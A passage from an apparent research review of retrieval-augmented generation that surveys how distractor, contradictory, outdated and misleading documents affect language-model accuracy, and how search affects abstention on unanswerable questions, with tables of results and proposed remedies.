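*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) uses real documents found by searching. Each of its 270 questions has one source document, with a median length of 28 pages. The researchers added two or four documents of 10 to 40 pages each, either on the same topic or taken from the hard negatives of other questions. Those taken from other questions serve as random documents of similar length, so comparing the two types separates the effect of topic from the effect of a longer prompt.

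| Accuracy | Source only | 2 related | 2 random | 4 related | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.763 | 0.737 | 0.767 | 0.707 | 0.748 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 0.711 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.744 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.682 | 0.707 |

Only gpt-5-mini showed the expected pattern at both sizes, and the gap between related and random documents was statistically significant when the two sizes were combined (*p* = 0.016). Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed. Grok 4.3 lost accuracy mainly with four related documents. The effects are small, and each figure comes from a single run. Prompts with related documents were 6–11% longer than those with random ones by median character count, so length could explain part of the gap.

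### Competition for the model's attention

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for these losses. A language model's attention mechanism scores each part of the prompt and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Parts with larger shares have more influence on the next word. The paper simplifies this process to one decisive piece of evidence and *N* distractors that compete for these shares.

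1. Call the evidence's score *S* and the distractors' scores *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ. The evidence's share of attention is exp(*S*/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*S*/τ) and all the terms exp(*Z*ᵢ/τ). The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.
2. The evidence's score has a ceiling, γ, that does not rise as the prompt gets longer. The distractors' scores vary independently around zero, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
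3. The model needs at least a share ρ to use the evidence. Below that, its accuracy is at most a base rate *a*₀, which it could reach by guessing or from memory.
4. A single distractor can push the evidence's share down to ρ. It does so if its score reaches *b* = γ + τ log((1 − ρ)/ρ).
5. Let *r* be the probability that one distractor stays below *b*. All *N* stay below it with probability *r*ᴺ, which shrinks as *N* grows.
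6. Accuracy is therefore at most *a*₀ + (1 − *a*₀) × *r*ᴺ.

Suppose each distractor has a 1% chance of reaching the threshold, so *r* = 0.99, and the base rate is 20%. The upper limit on accuracy is then 92% with 10 distractors, 49% with 100 and 21% with 500. To prevent this decline, the evidence's score would have to rise roughly in line with σ√(2 log *N*), which increases by only about 40% between 100 and 10,000 distractors.

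In this account, *N* is the number of distractors whose scores can come close to the evidence's score, which Ghaffari and colleagues call the effective distractor count. Unrelated text lengthens the prompt but adds little to this count, while hard negatives from a strong retriever add a lot. That would explain why related passages usually do more damage than random ones.

The evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. Ghaffari and colleagues measured attention inside two small models and found that the scores did not follow a normal distribution, though the highest ones were mostly near the predicted size. In a separate test, GPT-4o had to find one fact among similar decoys. It succeeded in 10 of 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in 8 of 10 at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. The formula predicts that success should keep falling rather than level off, but ten trials per length are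 too few to show whether it does.

In one experiment, Gemma 3 4B had to report a secret code from a prompt with 50 other sentences, some of which were decoys that gave a different code in identical wording. Accuracy was 100% with no decoys, 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five. It stayed at 100% with up to 400 sentences of ordinary filler and no decoys. A simpler explanation for the drop is that if the sentences differ only in the number, nothing in the prompt shows which code is right, so the model can only guess. Guessing would give 50%, 33% and 17%, which is close to the results given that each is based on only 15 trials.

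### Whether the extra gold passages outweigh the harm

A better retriever also finds the gold passage more often, and experiments that always supply that passage leave out this benefit. The accuracy table from Amiraz and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how large the benefit must be to offset the harm from harder distractors. In an extreme case, every gold passage comes with a weak distractor before the upgrade and a hard one afterwards, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on those questions falls from 80.1% to 75.2%. If the old retriever found the gold passage for 60% of questions, the new one must find it for about 64% to produce as many correct answers.

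That estimate leaves out questions for which the gold passage is missing. If accuracy on those hypothetically fell from 20% to 10%, the new retriever would have to find the gold passage for about 71% of questions. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, recall rose by 12 to 28 points for the five agents tabulated earlier, which may be why their accuracy rose despite any extra distraction. An upgrade that adds only two or three points of recall could offset much less distraction.

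Cuconasu and colleagues also ran a test with real search results, which were not guaranteed to include the gold passage. BM25's top ten passages included one with the answer for 67% of questions, against 61% for an embedding retriever. Llama 2 answered 24.5% of questions correctly with BM25 and 21.1% with the embedding retriever. The retriever that found the answer more often also led to more correct responses, although this test used the restrictive prompt that Mazuryk and colleagues later criticised.

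Ghaffari and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 100 questions, each of which needed two supporting paragraphs. They placed these paragraphs in prompts of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens, then compared answers from the full prompt with answers from only the 16 paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. Up to 32,000 tokens, accuracy with the full prompt stayed at about 65%, and filtering with BM25 made no measurable difference.

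At 512,000 tokens, accuracy with the full prompt was 57%. Filtering with BM25 kept both supporting paragraphs for 79 of the 100 questions and raised accuracy on those from 59.5% to 70.9%. But it discarded needed evidence for the other 21, so accuracy over all the questions was only 59%. When Ghaffari and colleagues kept 192 paragraphs, BM25 retained the evidence for 93% of the questions and accuracy rose to 64%. The seven-point gain over the full prompt is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 14 points.

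Finding the gold passage may also protect the generator from the wrong ones. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built 959 multiple-choice questions, each with a gold passage and a near-miss passage, which was true but about the wrong year, place or namesake. For example, a question about California's minimum wage in 2015 might come with the figure for 2016. They tested six open models on questions that each model could answer without any passages. The near-miss passage led the models to the wrong option in 29.3% of cases when it appeared alone, and in 0.9% when the gold passage was beside it. False passages led the models to the wrong option in 21.0% of cases even when the gold passage was present.

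These near misses were far less harmful than the hard distractors in the study by Amiraz and colleagues, probably because the two studies selected passages and questions differently. Amiraz and colleagues picked passages because they misled the model, while Wang and colleagues used plain statements with an explicit date, place or name, and only questions whose answers the models knew. Ordinary search results may fall in between. If so, a strong retriever's hard negatives mostly cause harm on questions where the retriever misses the gold passage.

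### Training generators to resist distraction

Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used the retriever's top five results, and another used the reranker's top five. A third used the most distracting passages available, and half of its prompts contained no relevant passage. On WebQuestions, the 3B model answered 49.7% of questions correctly after training on the third set, against 42.1% after training on the retriever's results, the largest gain in the study. The 8B model gained less, and on PopQA it scored slightly lower after training on the third set than after training on the reranked passages.

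Most of the improvement came from questions without a relevant passage. On Natural Questions, training on hard distractors instead of the retriever's results raised the 8B model's accuracy on such questions from 21.0% to 32.0%, but lowered it from 62.4% to 59.8% when a relevant passage was present. The training rewarded the correct answer even when nothing in the prompt supported it, so the model may have learned to rely more on its memory. That is an improvement if only correctness matters, but an owner who wants the system to abstain without evidence might consider it worse.

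Training on distractors can also make a model perform worse. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked examples with distractors, and its average score on 11 tasks with hard negatives fell from 24.6 to 16.7. They attribute such losses to the model forgetting earlier skills. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, raised the score to 31.5. Adding a reward for identifying the useful information raised it to 33.4. Results varied by model, and the same fine-tuning helped a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

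Some remedies need no training. Jin and colleagues placed the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and end of the prompt, because models tend to overlook the middle. This improved accuracy when there were many passages but made almost no difference when there were few. Wang and colleagues told models to use only passages that applied to the question and to abstain if none did. This roughly halved the errors from near-miss passages, mainly because the models abstained far more often, but it also lowered accuracy even when the gold passage was present.

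Gemini 3.5 Flash's steady scores in *MUDDLE* are the best sign in these experiments that newer models can resist distraction, but distractors still lower the scores of other recent models. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash on questions about changing facts, with both natural and adversarial distractors. Neither reranking nor filtering the documents brought any of the three back to the score it reached with only the gold evidence, which was 70.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Wang and colleagues used two recent ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to check their questions, but the largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters.

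## Experiments with contradictory documents

Most of the wrong passages in those experiments did not answer the user's question. But two passages can both answer the question and contradict each other. Retrieval measures usually count both as relevant, so a better search tends to return both.

Large collections contain old versions of documents, minority views and plain errors. Suppose ten documents answer a question and one of them is out of date. If the search finds that one as easily as the others, the chance of retrieving it equals the recall, which is 30% for a retriever that finds three of the ten and 90% for one that finds nine. Similarly, Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) note in *EVIDENTIALRAG* that adding passages to a prompt makes it more likely to include a correct source, but also more likely to include incompatible ones.

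However, a weak retriever is not safer. If it returns only the outdated document, nothing in the prompt shows that the document is outdated. Higher recall exposes some of these errors by also retrieving documents that disagree, and the generator then has to handle the conflict.

Disagreements between retrieved documents seem to be common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, with two of the same authors, in which 25% of questions brought up contradictory evidence even though they were unambiguous. Most experiments fix the documents in advance, so they measure how generators handle disagreement but not how much of it a particular retriever upgrade would add.

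### What a good answer does with a disagreement

How a system should respond to a knowledge conflict depends mainly on the cause. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts conflicts between documents by cause and defines the right behaviour for each.

| Cause | Example question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| A fact changed | How many exoplanets do we know of? | Gives the latest figure and may mention older ones |
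| A source is wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Gives the right date and ignores the wrong one |
| People disagree | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describes the competing views neutrally |
| The question has several meanings | Who has the biggest airport? | Gives an answer for each meaning |

The answers to the airport question involve no real contradiction, because one airport has the most land and another has the most passengers. A system could also ask the user which meaning they intend, but Cattan and colleagues left that option out because they wanted a single approach for all types of conflict.

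It can be hard to identify why documents appear to contradict each other. For example, a search for when Toyota "first came" returns snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. They look contradictory, but the full articles show that the dates refer to different events in the company's history.

A document can disagree with the model's training for the same reasons. The model should update its answer if the document is newer than the training data, but keep it if the document contains a mistake. The prompt can look the same in both cases, so neither always trusting the documents nor always trusting the model works as a rule.

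### Two versions of a policy

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy document amended from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions are almost identical, so an embedding search rates them about equally similar to a question about the policy. Without dates, the retriever cannot identify the current one.

In one hypothetical case, a shop's index contains both the current version of its returns policy and an outdated one. A customer asks how long they have to return an item. The shop's old retriever finds the current version and an irrelevant page about shipping, while its new retriever finds both versions.

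| Invented example | Old retriever | New retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Passages returned | 60-day policy, shipping page | 60-day policy, 30-day policy |
| Precision | 1/2 | 1 |
| Recall | 1/2 | 1 |
| Answer | 60 days | 30 days |
| Faithfulness | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Yes | No |

If testers judge relevance by topic, the new retriever gets perfect scores even though the answer is wrong. The faithfulness score doesn't reveal the error, because the 30-day policy fully supports the answer. An answer of 60 days would have scored the same, so faithfulness can't be used to decide between two incompatible answers that both have support.

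The testers could instead label the 30-day version irrelevant. Both retrievers would then have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, and the upgrade would no longer look like an improvement. But someone would have to revise the labels after every amendment, and the right labels would still depend on the question. If a customer asks which policy applied to a purchase last year, the old version may be the gold passage.

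*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) tested this problem with 100 questions about 34 software documents, many of them successive versions of the same page. One question asked about the stability of a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming tool. A standard system retrieved similar passages about three versions, including the right one, but the passages about the other two misled the model.

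The proposed remedy is to record each document's version in advance and, when a question names a version, to search only that version. With the model DeepSeek-R1 70B, this raised accuracy from 55% to 100% on the 20 questions about a specific version, and from 58% to 90% on the full set. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the full set rose only from 47% to 55%. The smaller model also had to extract the version numbers and interpret the questions, so it may have made mistakes before it began to answer.

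The filter works best when the question specifies a version. The shop's customer doesn't specify one, so the system would have to assume that they want the current policy. Deleting old versions would solve that problem, but some questions are about the changes themselves and can't be answered without the old versions. Ten of the test questions were about changes that no release note recorded, such as when a function disappeared. The standard system and a rival got at most one of them right, and VersionRAG got six.

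### When the documents disagree with each other

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions and ran most of them through Google Search. Expert annotators then read the results and labelled the type of conflict, if any. About 65% of the questions had some kind of conflict, but this figure is a poor guide to ordinary searches because the researchers chose questions likely to produce one. The annotators found only five cases in which a source was simply wrong.

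Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, did well on the usual measures. The search results supported 96.2% of its factual sentences, and its responses included the correct answer for 90.8% of the questions that had only one. But it handled the disagreement correctly for only 68.3% of questions. An LLM judge gave these scores, and its scores for handling disagreement matched those of human graders in 89% of the cases they checked.

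| Type of question | Handled correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 |
| Several meanings | 83.3 |
| Outdated or wrong source | 74.2 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 |

One answer to the *Prison Break* question shows how the scores can diverge. It correctly gave the season's premiere date as April 4, 2017, and then said the season "was released on May 30, 2017", the date of the last episode. Each sentence had a source, and the answer included the correct date, but a reader would not know which date to believe.

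On disputed questions, the model often gave only one side or leaned heavily towards it. When there was no conflict, or when one source was merely out of date, it often hedged. A general push towards balance could therefore make one-sided answers less common but unnecessary hedging more common.

An earlier paper, *WikiContradict* (2024), tested models on 253 examples of contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had identified, and found that the models of the time often failed to recognise or manage them.

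Liu and colleagues developed a measure, also called ConflictScore, of how often an answer ignores disagreement between documents. As with faithfulness, a language model splits the answer into claims, but here it checks each claim against each document separately. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of conflicted claims, so lower is better. In one example, four of six claims are conflicted, for a score of 0.67. The same answer would get a perfect score on a standard factuality measure, because every claim has at least one supporting document.

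A second score measures how one-sided the opposition is. For each claim, it takes the documents that either support or contradict the claim and calculates the share that contradict it, then averages these shares across claims. For the shop's policy, one document supports the answer "30 days" and one contradicts it, so the answer scores 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. The correct answer, "60 days", gets the same scores. ConflictScore can therefore detect that an answer leaves out a disagreement, but not which side is right.

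Liu and colleagues used the measure to test whether models become more balanced when asked to. For each of 100 disputed questions, they gave each model the conflicting web pages and asked for a three-paragraph report. They compared a prompt that didn't mention conflict, one with a request for caution and balance, and one with detailed rules for attributing claims and noting disagreements.

| Share of conflicted claims | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed rules |
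|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The prompts made little difference, and Qwen3-32B scored worse with the detailed rules than with the plain prompt. The measure may be part of the reason. A report that attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B is balanced, but the judge splits it into separate claims and may count each one as conflicted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

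### When one side has more documents

The number of documents on each side also affects the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test of 500 questions with one to three valid answers each. One question asks when Michael Jordan was born, and the valid answers are 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. Some documents support a valid answer, some are irrelevant, and others contain an error that the researchers inserted, such as a birth year of 1998.

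An answer counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and none of the false ones. The best standard system, which used Llama 3.3 70B, scored 32.6%. This scoring is strict, so a user might still find many of the failed answers useful.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used 200 questions with two valid answers each. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one to three. All the documents were accurate and relevant, yet the standard system's score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model favouring the answer with more support and leaving out the other. When each valid answer had one document and the researchers added as many as three documents with the same false answer, the score fell by 46%.

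These results suggest that duplicates in an index can also cause errors. Suppose a company replaces its policy on the main website but leaves copies of the old one in a staff handbook, a training guide and an archived email. A retriever that finds all four documents gives the generator three copies of the old policy and one of the new, so the generator may repeat the old policy. Removing duplicates before the search would help, although copies in different formats are harder to detect.

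Medical research is a natural source of contradictions. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) asked six standard patient questions about each of 1,476 medicines, including what the medicine is for and how to take it. The reference answers came from Australia's official leaflets, and the evidence from research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. For each question, five language models received the abstracts most similar to the question, the ones that contradicted each other most, or the ones that contradicted each other least.

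Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent. Javadi and colleagues conclude that similarity alone is not enough for choosing medical evidence. The design can't completely isolate the effect of contradiction, because the most contradictory abstracts may also differ in relevance.

### When a document disagrees with the model

*ClashEval* (2024) compared cases in which only the model's own answer was right with cases in which only the document was right. GPT-4o followed the document in 60.8% of cases when the document was wrong and in 90.3% when it was right. Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often (31.3%) and right ones about as often (90.1%). A model that follows fewer wrong documents therefore doesn't necessarily follow fewer right ones.

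Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, ran a more tightly controlled test with newer models. It works as follows.

1. The model answers a question without any documents. Only the questions it gets right count towards the main score.
2. The researchers take a passage that supports the correct answer and edit one assertion so that it supports a specific wrong answer of the same kind. For example, they might change the city where an institute was founded.
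3. The model answers again with the edited passage in the prompt.
4. The misleading rate is the share of these questions on which the model now gives the planted wrong answer and not the correct one.

The misleading rate counts only the questions where the model switched from the right answer to the planted wrong one. Ordinary accuracy would mix these with questions the model could never answer.

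Zhou and colleagues also varied the instructions. A "strict" prompt told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. A "soft" prompt told it to prefer its own knowledge if the documents contradicted well-known facts. The table gives misleading rates for five of the 15 systems on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the answer within the passage.

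| System | Strict prompt (%) | Soft prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3 | 26.0 |
| Search-R1 | 49.6 | 41.3 |

The strict prompt produced a higher rate for every system, and the average gap ranged from 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three question sets. Models generally adopted the wrong answer most often when it came near the end of the passage. Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, and three similar systems often switched to the wrong answer under either prompt. That might be a side effect of learning to rely on search results, but the systems differ in other ways too.

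As expected, models followed wrong documents more often when the strict prompt included an instruction to follow the documents. The strict prompt also had no clear benefit. With unedited documents, it changed average accuracy on TriviaQA by half a point or less in each group of models.

A separate check of two small models on 500 questions gave results in the same direction. On questions the models had answered correctly without documents, the strict prompt raised the misleading rate from 50.5% to 64.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 54.2% to 63.8% for Qwen3-8B. On questions they had answered incorrectly, accurate documents led to the right answer about 70% to 73% of the time with either prompt.

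However, the soft prompt is not always the better choice. Every edit in *RAG-Stress* was false, so a model that kept its old answer was always right. If the document had described a real change that happened after training, keeping the old answer would have been a mistake. The case for following the document is even clearer with a company's internal policies, because the model has no reliable knowledge of them.

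### Remedies

Cattan and colleagues asked models to identify the type of conflict before answering, which raised the share of questions handled correctly by about nine percentage points on average. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 36.2% to 73.3% on questions with conflicting opinions but fell from 78.4% to 74.7% on questions without a conflict. When the researchers supplied the correct type, the average gain was 24 points. The models could therefore often write a suitable answer but failed to recognise which kind of answer a question needed. The best model identified the type correctly for 65.3% of questions.

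This gain contrasts with the weak effect of the balanced prompts in *ConflictScore*. The tasks and measures differed, but so did the instructions. Asking a model for the type of conflict makes it first consider whether balance is appropriate, which it is left to work out for itself when it is only told to be balanced.

Another approach is to filter out unreliable passages. The well-known method Self-RAG has the model judge the retrieved passages and its own drafts as it works. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Self-RAG with six other methods, all using GPT-4o-mini, on ConflictQA, a set of questions for which documents contradict the model's own knowledge.

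| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Self-RAG | 47.8 |
| Standard retrieval | 49.2 |
| Single best passage after reranking | 52.3 |
| Corrective RAG | 54.1 |
| Removing contradictory passages | 57.8 |
| One prompt to find and resolve conflicts | 63.1 |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9 |

Self-RAG scored slightly below standard retrieval on ConflictQA and two other question sets. The gap on ConflictQA was only about 18 of 1,250 questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that Self-RAG probably filtered out too much of the contradicting evidence, but they did not test this explanation.

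Hossain and colleagues got the opposite result on the same benchmark. With Llama 3 70B as the generator, Self-RAG gave an exactly matching answer to 45.1% of questions, compared with 38.4% for standard retrieval. Both teams chose their own generator for Self-RAG, so neither tested the original method directly. Together, the results don't establish that Self-RAG makes conflicts worse.

ConflictRAG works in three stages. First, a small classifier compares the passages in pairs to find conflicts and passes uncertain cases to a language model. The system then sorts each conflict into one of three types. For factual conflicts, it ranks the sources by qualities such as authority and recency. If the facts have changed, it prefers the newest source, and if the conflict is one of opinion, it presents all sides. Finally, the generator writes an answer that notes the disagreement.

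Most of ConflictRAG's advantage doesn't require the full system, since a single prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to find, classify and resolve conflicts achieved about 14 of the 20 points that ConflictRAG gained over standard retrieval. The remaining lead is somewhat uncertain because Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on other questions from ConflictQA, and estimate that the LLM judge's bias toward well-structured answers accounted for 2.2 to 2.5 points.

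One of ConflictRAG's rules is to use the model's answer based on the documents when it differs from the model's answer without them. This is the right choice when a fact has changed recently, but it is risky because the document may be wrong, and *RAG-Stress* counts following a wrong document as an error.

A model can also revise its answer after a check for conflicts. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, using ten web pages for each question. They then told each model which of its claims were in conflict and asked it to answer again. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence raised it to 86.8%. Among the questions with a detected conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 wrong answers and changed 5 right answers to wrong ones.

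GPT-4.1-mini gained only one point. In one failure that Liu and colleagues describe, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling gum but not chewing it. It then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages claimed otherwise. The check made the model detect the disagreement, but most of the pages were wrong.

The paper that introduced RAMDocs also tested a method that gives each document to a separate copy of the model, to keep the model from ignoring answers that appear in fewer documents. The copies debate their answers for up to three rounds, and another copy writes the final answer. The method reduced the effect of having more documents support one answer than another, but the overall score with Llama 3.3 70B rose only from 32.6% to 34.4%. The score still fell as the number of false documents increased.

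Hossain and colleagues' system, EvidentialRAG, calculates how much the retrieved passages disagree and uses the result to decide whether to answer.

1. A small language model scores how strongly each passage supports each possible answer. Say each version of the policy gets 8 points for its own number of days and 0 for the other.
2. The system adds one point per possible answer to each passage's total, which gives 8 + 2 = 10. The passage's belief in its own answer is 8/10 = 0.8, and its uncertainty is 2/10 = 0.2.
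3. The conflict between the passages is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Their shared uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
4. The system converts 60% of the conflict into uncertainty, for a total of 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.424.
5. Below 0.35, the system answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65, it explains that the sources disagree. At 0.65 or more, it abstains.

Here the system would tell the customer that its sources disagree. A traditional way of combining evidence discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which would leave an uncertainty of only 0.04/0.36 = 0.11. The system would then answer directly under the same thresholds, even though the two policies have equal support.

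Reporting both numbers is better than confidently stating the old one, but the customer needs to know that the limit is now 60 days. EvidentialRAG cannot identify the current limit because it treats all passages as equally reliable and doesn't use their dates. Hossain and colleagues list source credibility as future work.

The experiment tested EvidentialRAG on questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence, from a benchmark called CRAG. The share of responses with an unsupported or contradicted claim was 68.4% with standard retrieval, 45.3% with Corrective RAG and 34.8% with EvidentialRAG. EvidentialRAG acknowledged and explained 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 12.1% for standard retrieval.

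EvidentialRAG also abstained on 39.2% of these questions, compared with 5.2% for standard retrieval, so part of the reduction in errors came from answering less often. In about 27% of the cases where it abstained or gave no definite answer, the evidence would have justified a definite answer. On MuSiQue, where the documents did not conflict, it abstained on only 5.2% of questions and gave more correct answers than standard retrieval.

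## Comparisons with and without search: questions that have no answer

Most of the questions in these experiments had an answer. Users also ask questions that have none, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and a model should abstain from answering those. Language models abstain about half the time without a search tool and somewhat less often with one.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models, from Llama 3.2 3B to o4-mini and Kimi-K2, with and without search. They matched 594 unanswerable questions with 594 answerable ones of similar wording and length, so that neither factor would explain a difference between the two sets. With search, a model could query Wikipedia up to ten times per question but didn't have to. An LLM judge graded the responses and counted requests for clarification and corrections of mistaken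 premises as abstentions.

On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The changes of 24.0% and 12.8% that Xie and colleagues report are relative. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 13.3 and correct abstention fell by 7.0.

| Type of question | Unanswerable example | Correct answers to matched questions (%) | Correct abstention (%) |
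|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 40.7 → 60.2 | 65.0 → 60.4 |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8 → 65.3 | 69.6 → 60.7 |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8 → 80.6 | 27.7 → 22.0 |

With search, scores fell by the most points on false-premise questions and by the largest proportion, about a fifth, on missing-context questions. The models rarely abstained on missing-context questions even without search. Some of those failures probably do little harm, since many people who ask for the capital of Georgia without specifying the country or the state would be happy with "Tbilisi".

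Other failures are more serious. Without search, Kimi-K2 correctly answered that Atlantis has no accepted location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania. Without search, Llama 3.2 3B responded to the question "Who was playing when the shooting started?" with a request to specify which shooting. With search, it named a band that was on stage during a 2004 nightclub shooting in Ohio.

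The loss is real for some models but small for most. Hermes 3 3B, a small model, accounts for more than half of the average loss. Its rate of correct abstention on false-premise questions fell from 83.4% to 33.7%, and it did almost as badly on unknown questions. The other eight models lost only about 2.5 points on average across the three question types, and Kimi-K2 gained half a point. The judge was imperfect, agreeing with a human annotator on 84 of 100 responses.

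### When the losses outweigh the gains

Whether search helps overall depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. Let *u* be that share. Search then changes the percentage of correct responses by

13.3 × (1 − *u*) − 7.0 × *u*

This is zero when *u* = 13.3/20.3, so with equal weights, search lowers the total only if more than about 66% of the questions have no answer.

A wrong answer to an unanswerable question may do more harm than a missed answer to an ordinary one. If it does three times as much harm, the 7.0 becomes 21.0 and the threshold falls to 13.3/34.3, or about 39%. The separate figures for the three question types imply a slightly smaller drop in abstention, which would raise both thresholds by two or three percentage points.

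The thresholds also depend on the model and the questions. They rise to about 84% and 63% if Hermes 3 3B is excluded, and fall to 54% and 28% for missing-context questions alone, because search adds little on those questions. The share of unanswerable questions that a general question-answering service receives is probably far below any of these thresholds, in which case search is worth having. But Xie and colleagues took their questions from existing benchmarks, not real search logs, so a system's owner would have to measure both the share of unanswerable questions and the loss from search on the system's own traffic.

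### More searches, more reasoning and longer conversations

Xie and colleagues use the term over-searching for a model's tendency to keep searching when further searches no longer improve its responses. They measure it with a weighted token count, which adds the tokens the model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads, and 500 for each search. They divide the total for all responses by the number of correct ones. Search doubled the average count per correct response, from 382 to 765.

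In a separate check, successful runs were cut short to find the fewest searches that would have given the same result. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough.

A test of o4-mini varied the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. Average accuracy over the two halves rose from 57.4% with no search to 60.9% with up to three searches, and was 60.1% with up to 19. Between no search and up to 19 searches, correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, and the cost of a correct response kept rising, from 722 to 9,120.

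The evidence about reasoning is weaker. Setting o4-mini to reason for longer lowered correct abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions. A "deep research" version of the model abstained even less often, but it also differs from the ordinary version in ways other than how long it reasons.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to eight other questions before a fixed final one. As the conversation grew, abstention on the final question declined if the earlier questions were answerable, but held steady or improved slightly if they were unanswerable. A test that asks each question in a fresh session would not detect this effect.

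### What the search returns

Six of the models also searched three other sources.

| Source | Correct answers (%) | Correct abstention (%) | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia from 2025 | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Wikipedia from 2018 | 71.1 | 47.9 | 900 |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1 | 50.1 | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3 | 46.5 | 902 |

Live web search gave the best answers and the least abstention, but the other sources don't fit a pattern of better retrieval making models less cautious. The old Wikipedia led to worse answers and less abstention than the new one, and the noisy text led to about as much abstention as the new Wikipedia. The differences are only a few points, so the source seems to affect cost much more than caution.

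The content of the retrieved documents mattered far more. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. The models correctly abstained on 16–20% of these questions when none of the documents contained such a sign, and on 89–99% when all of them did.

This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because questions that bring up such documents may be easier to recognise as unanswerable anyway. Xie and colleagues tested the effect directly by adding ten invented documents per question to the collection, each explaining why the information was unavailable. Correct abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the search may have ranked the new documents too low, or that other documents outnumbered them.

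### Text that cannot support an answer

A question can also have an answer that the search failed to find. In 2024, Joren and colleagues called the retrieved text in this case insufficient, which they defined as incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Text is sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer.

In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the text says that he lives in Paris. The text is not enough to answer the question, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If it added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it would be enough.

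The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. An outdated returns policy would be sufficient on its own, but not alongside the new version if neither was dated. A live system can therefore apply the test without knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply it by listing the smaller questions that an answer depends on, checking each against the text and then giving a verdict. Its verdicts matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

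People had labelled the text insufficient in 52 of those examples. The leading models of the time abstained on half to two-thirds of them but also gave many wrong answers.

| Insufficient text | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |

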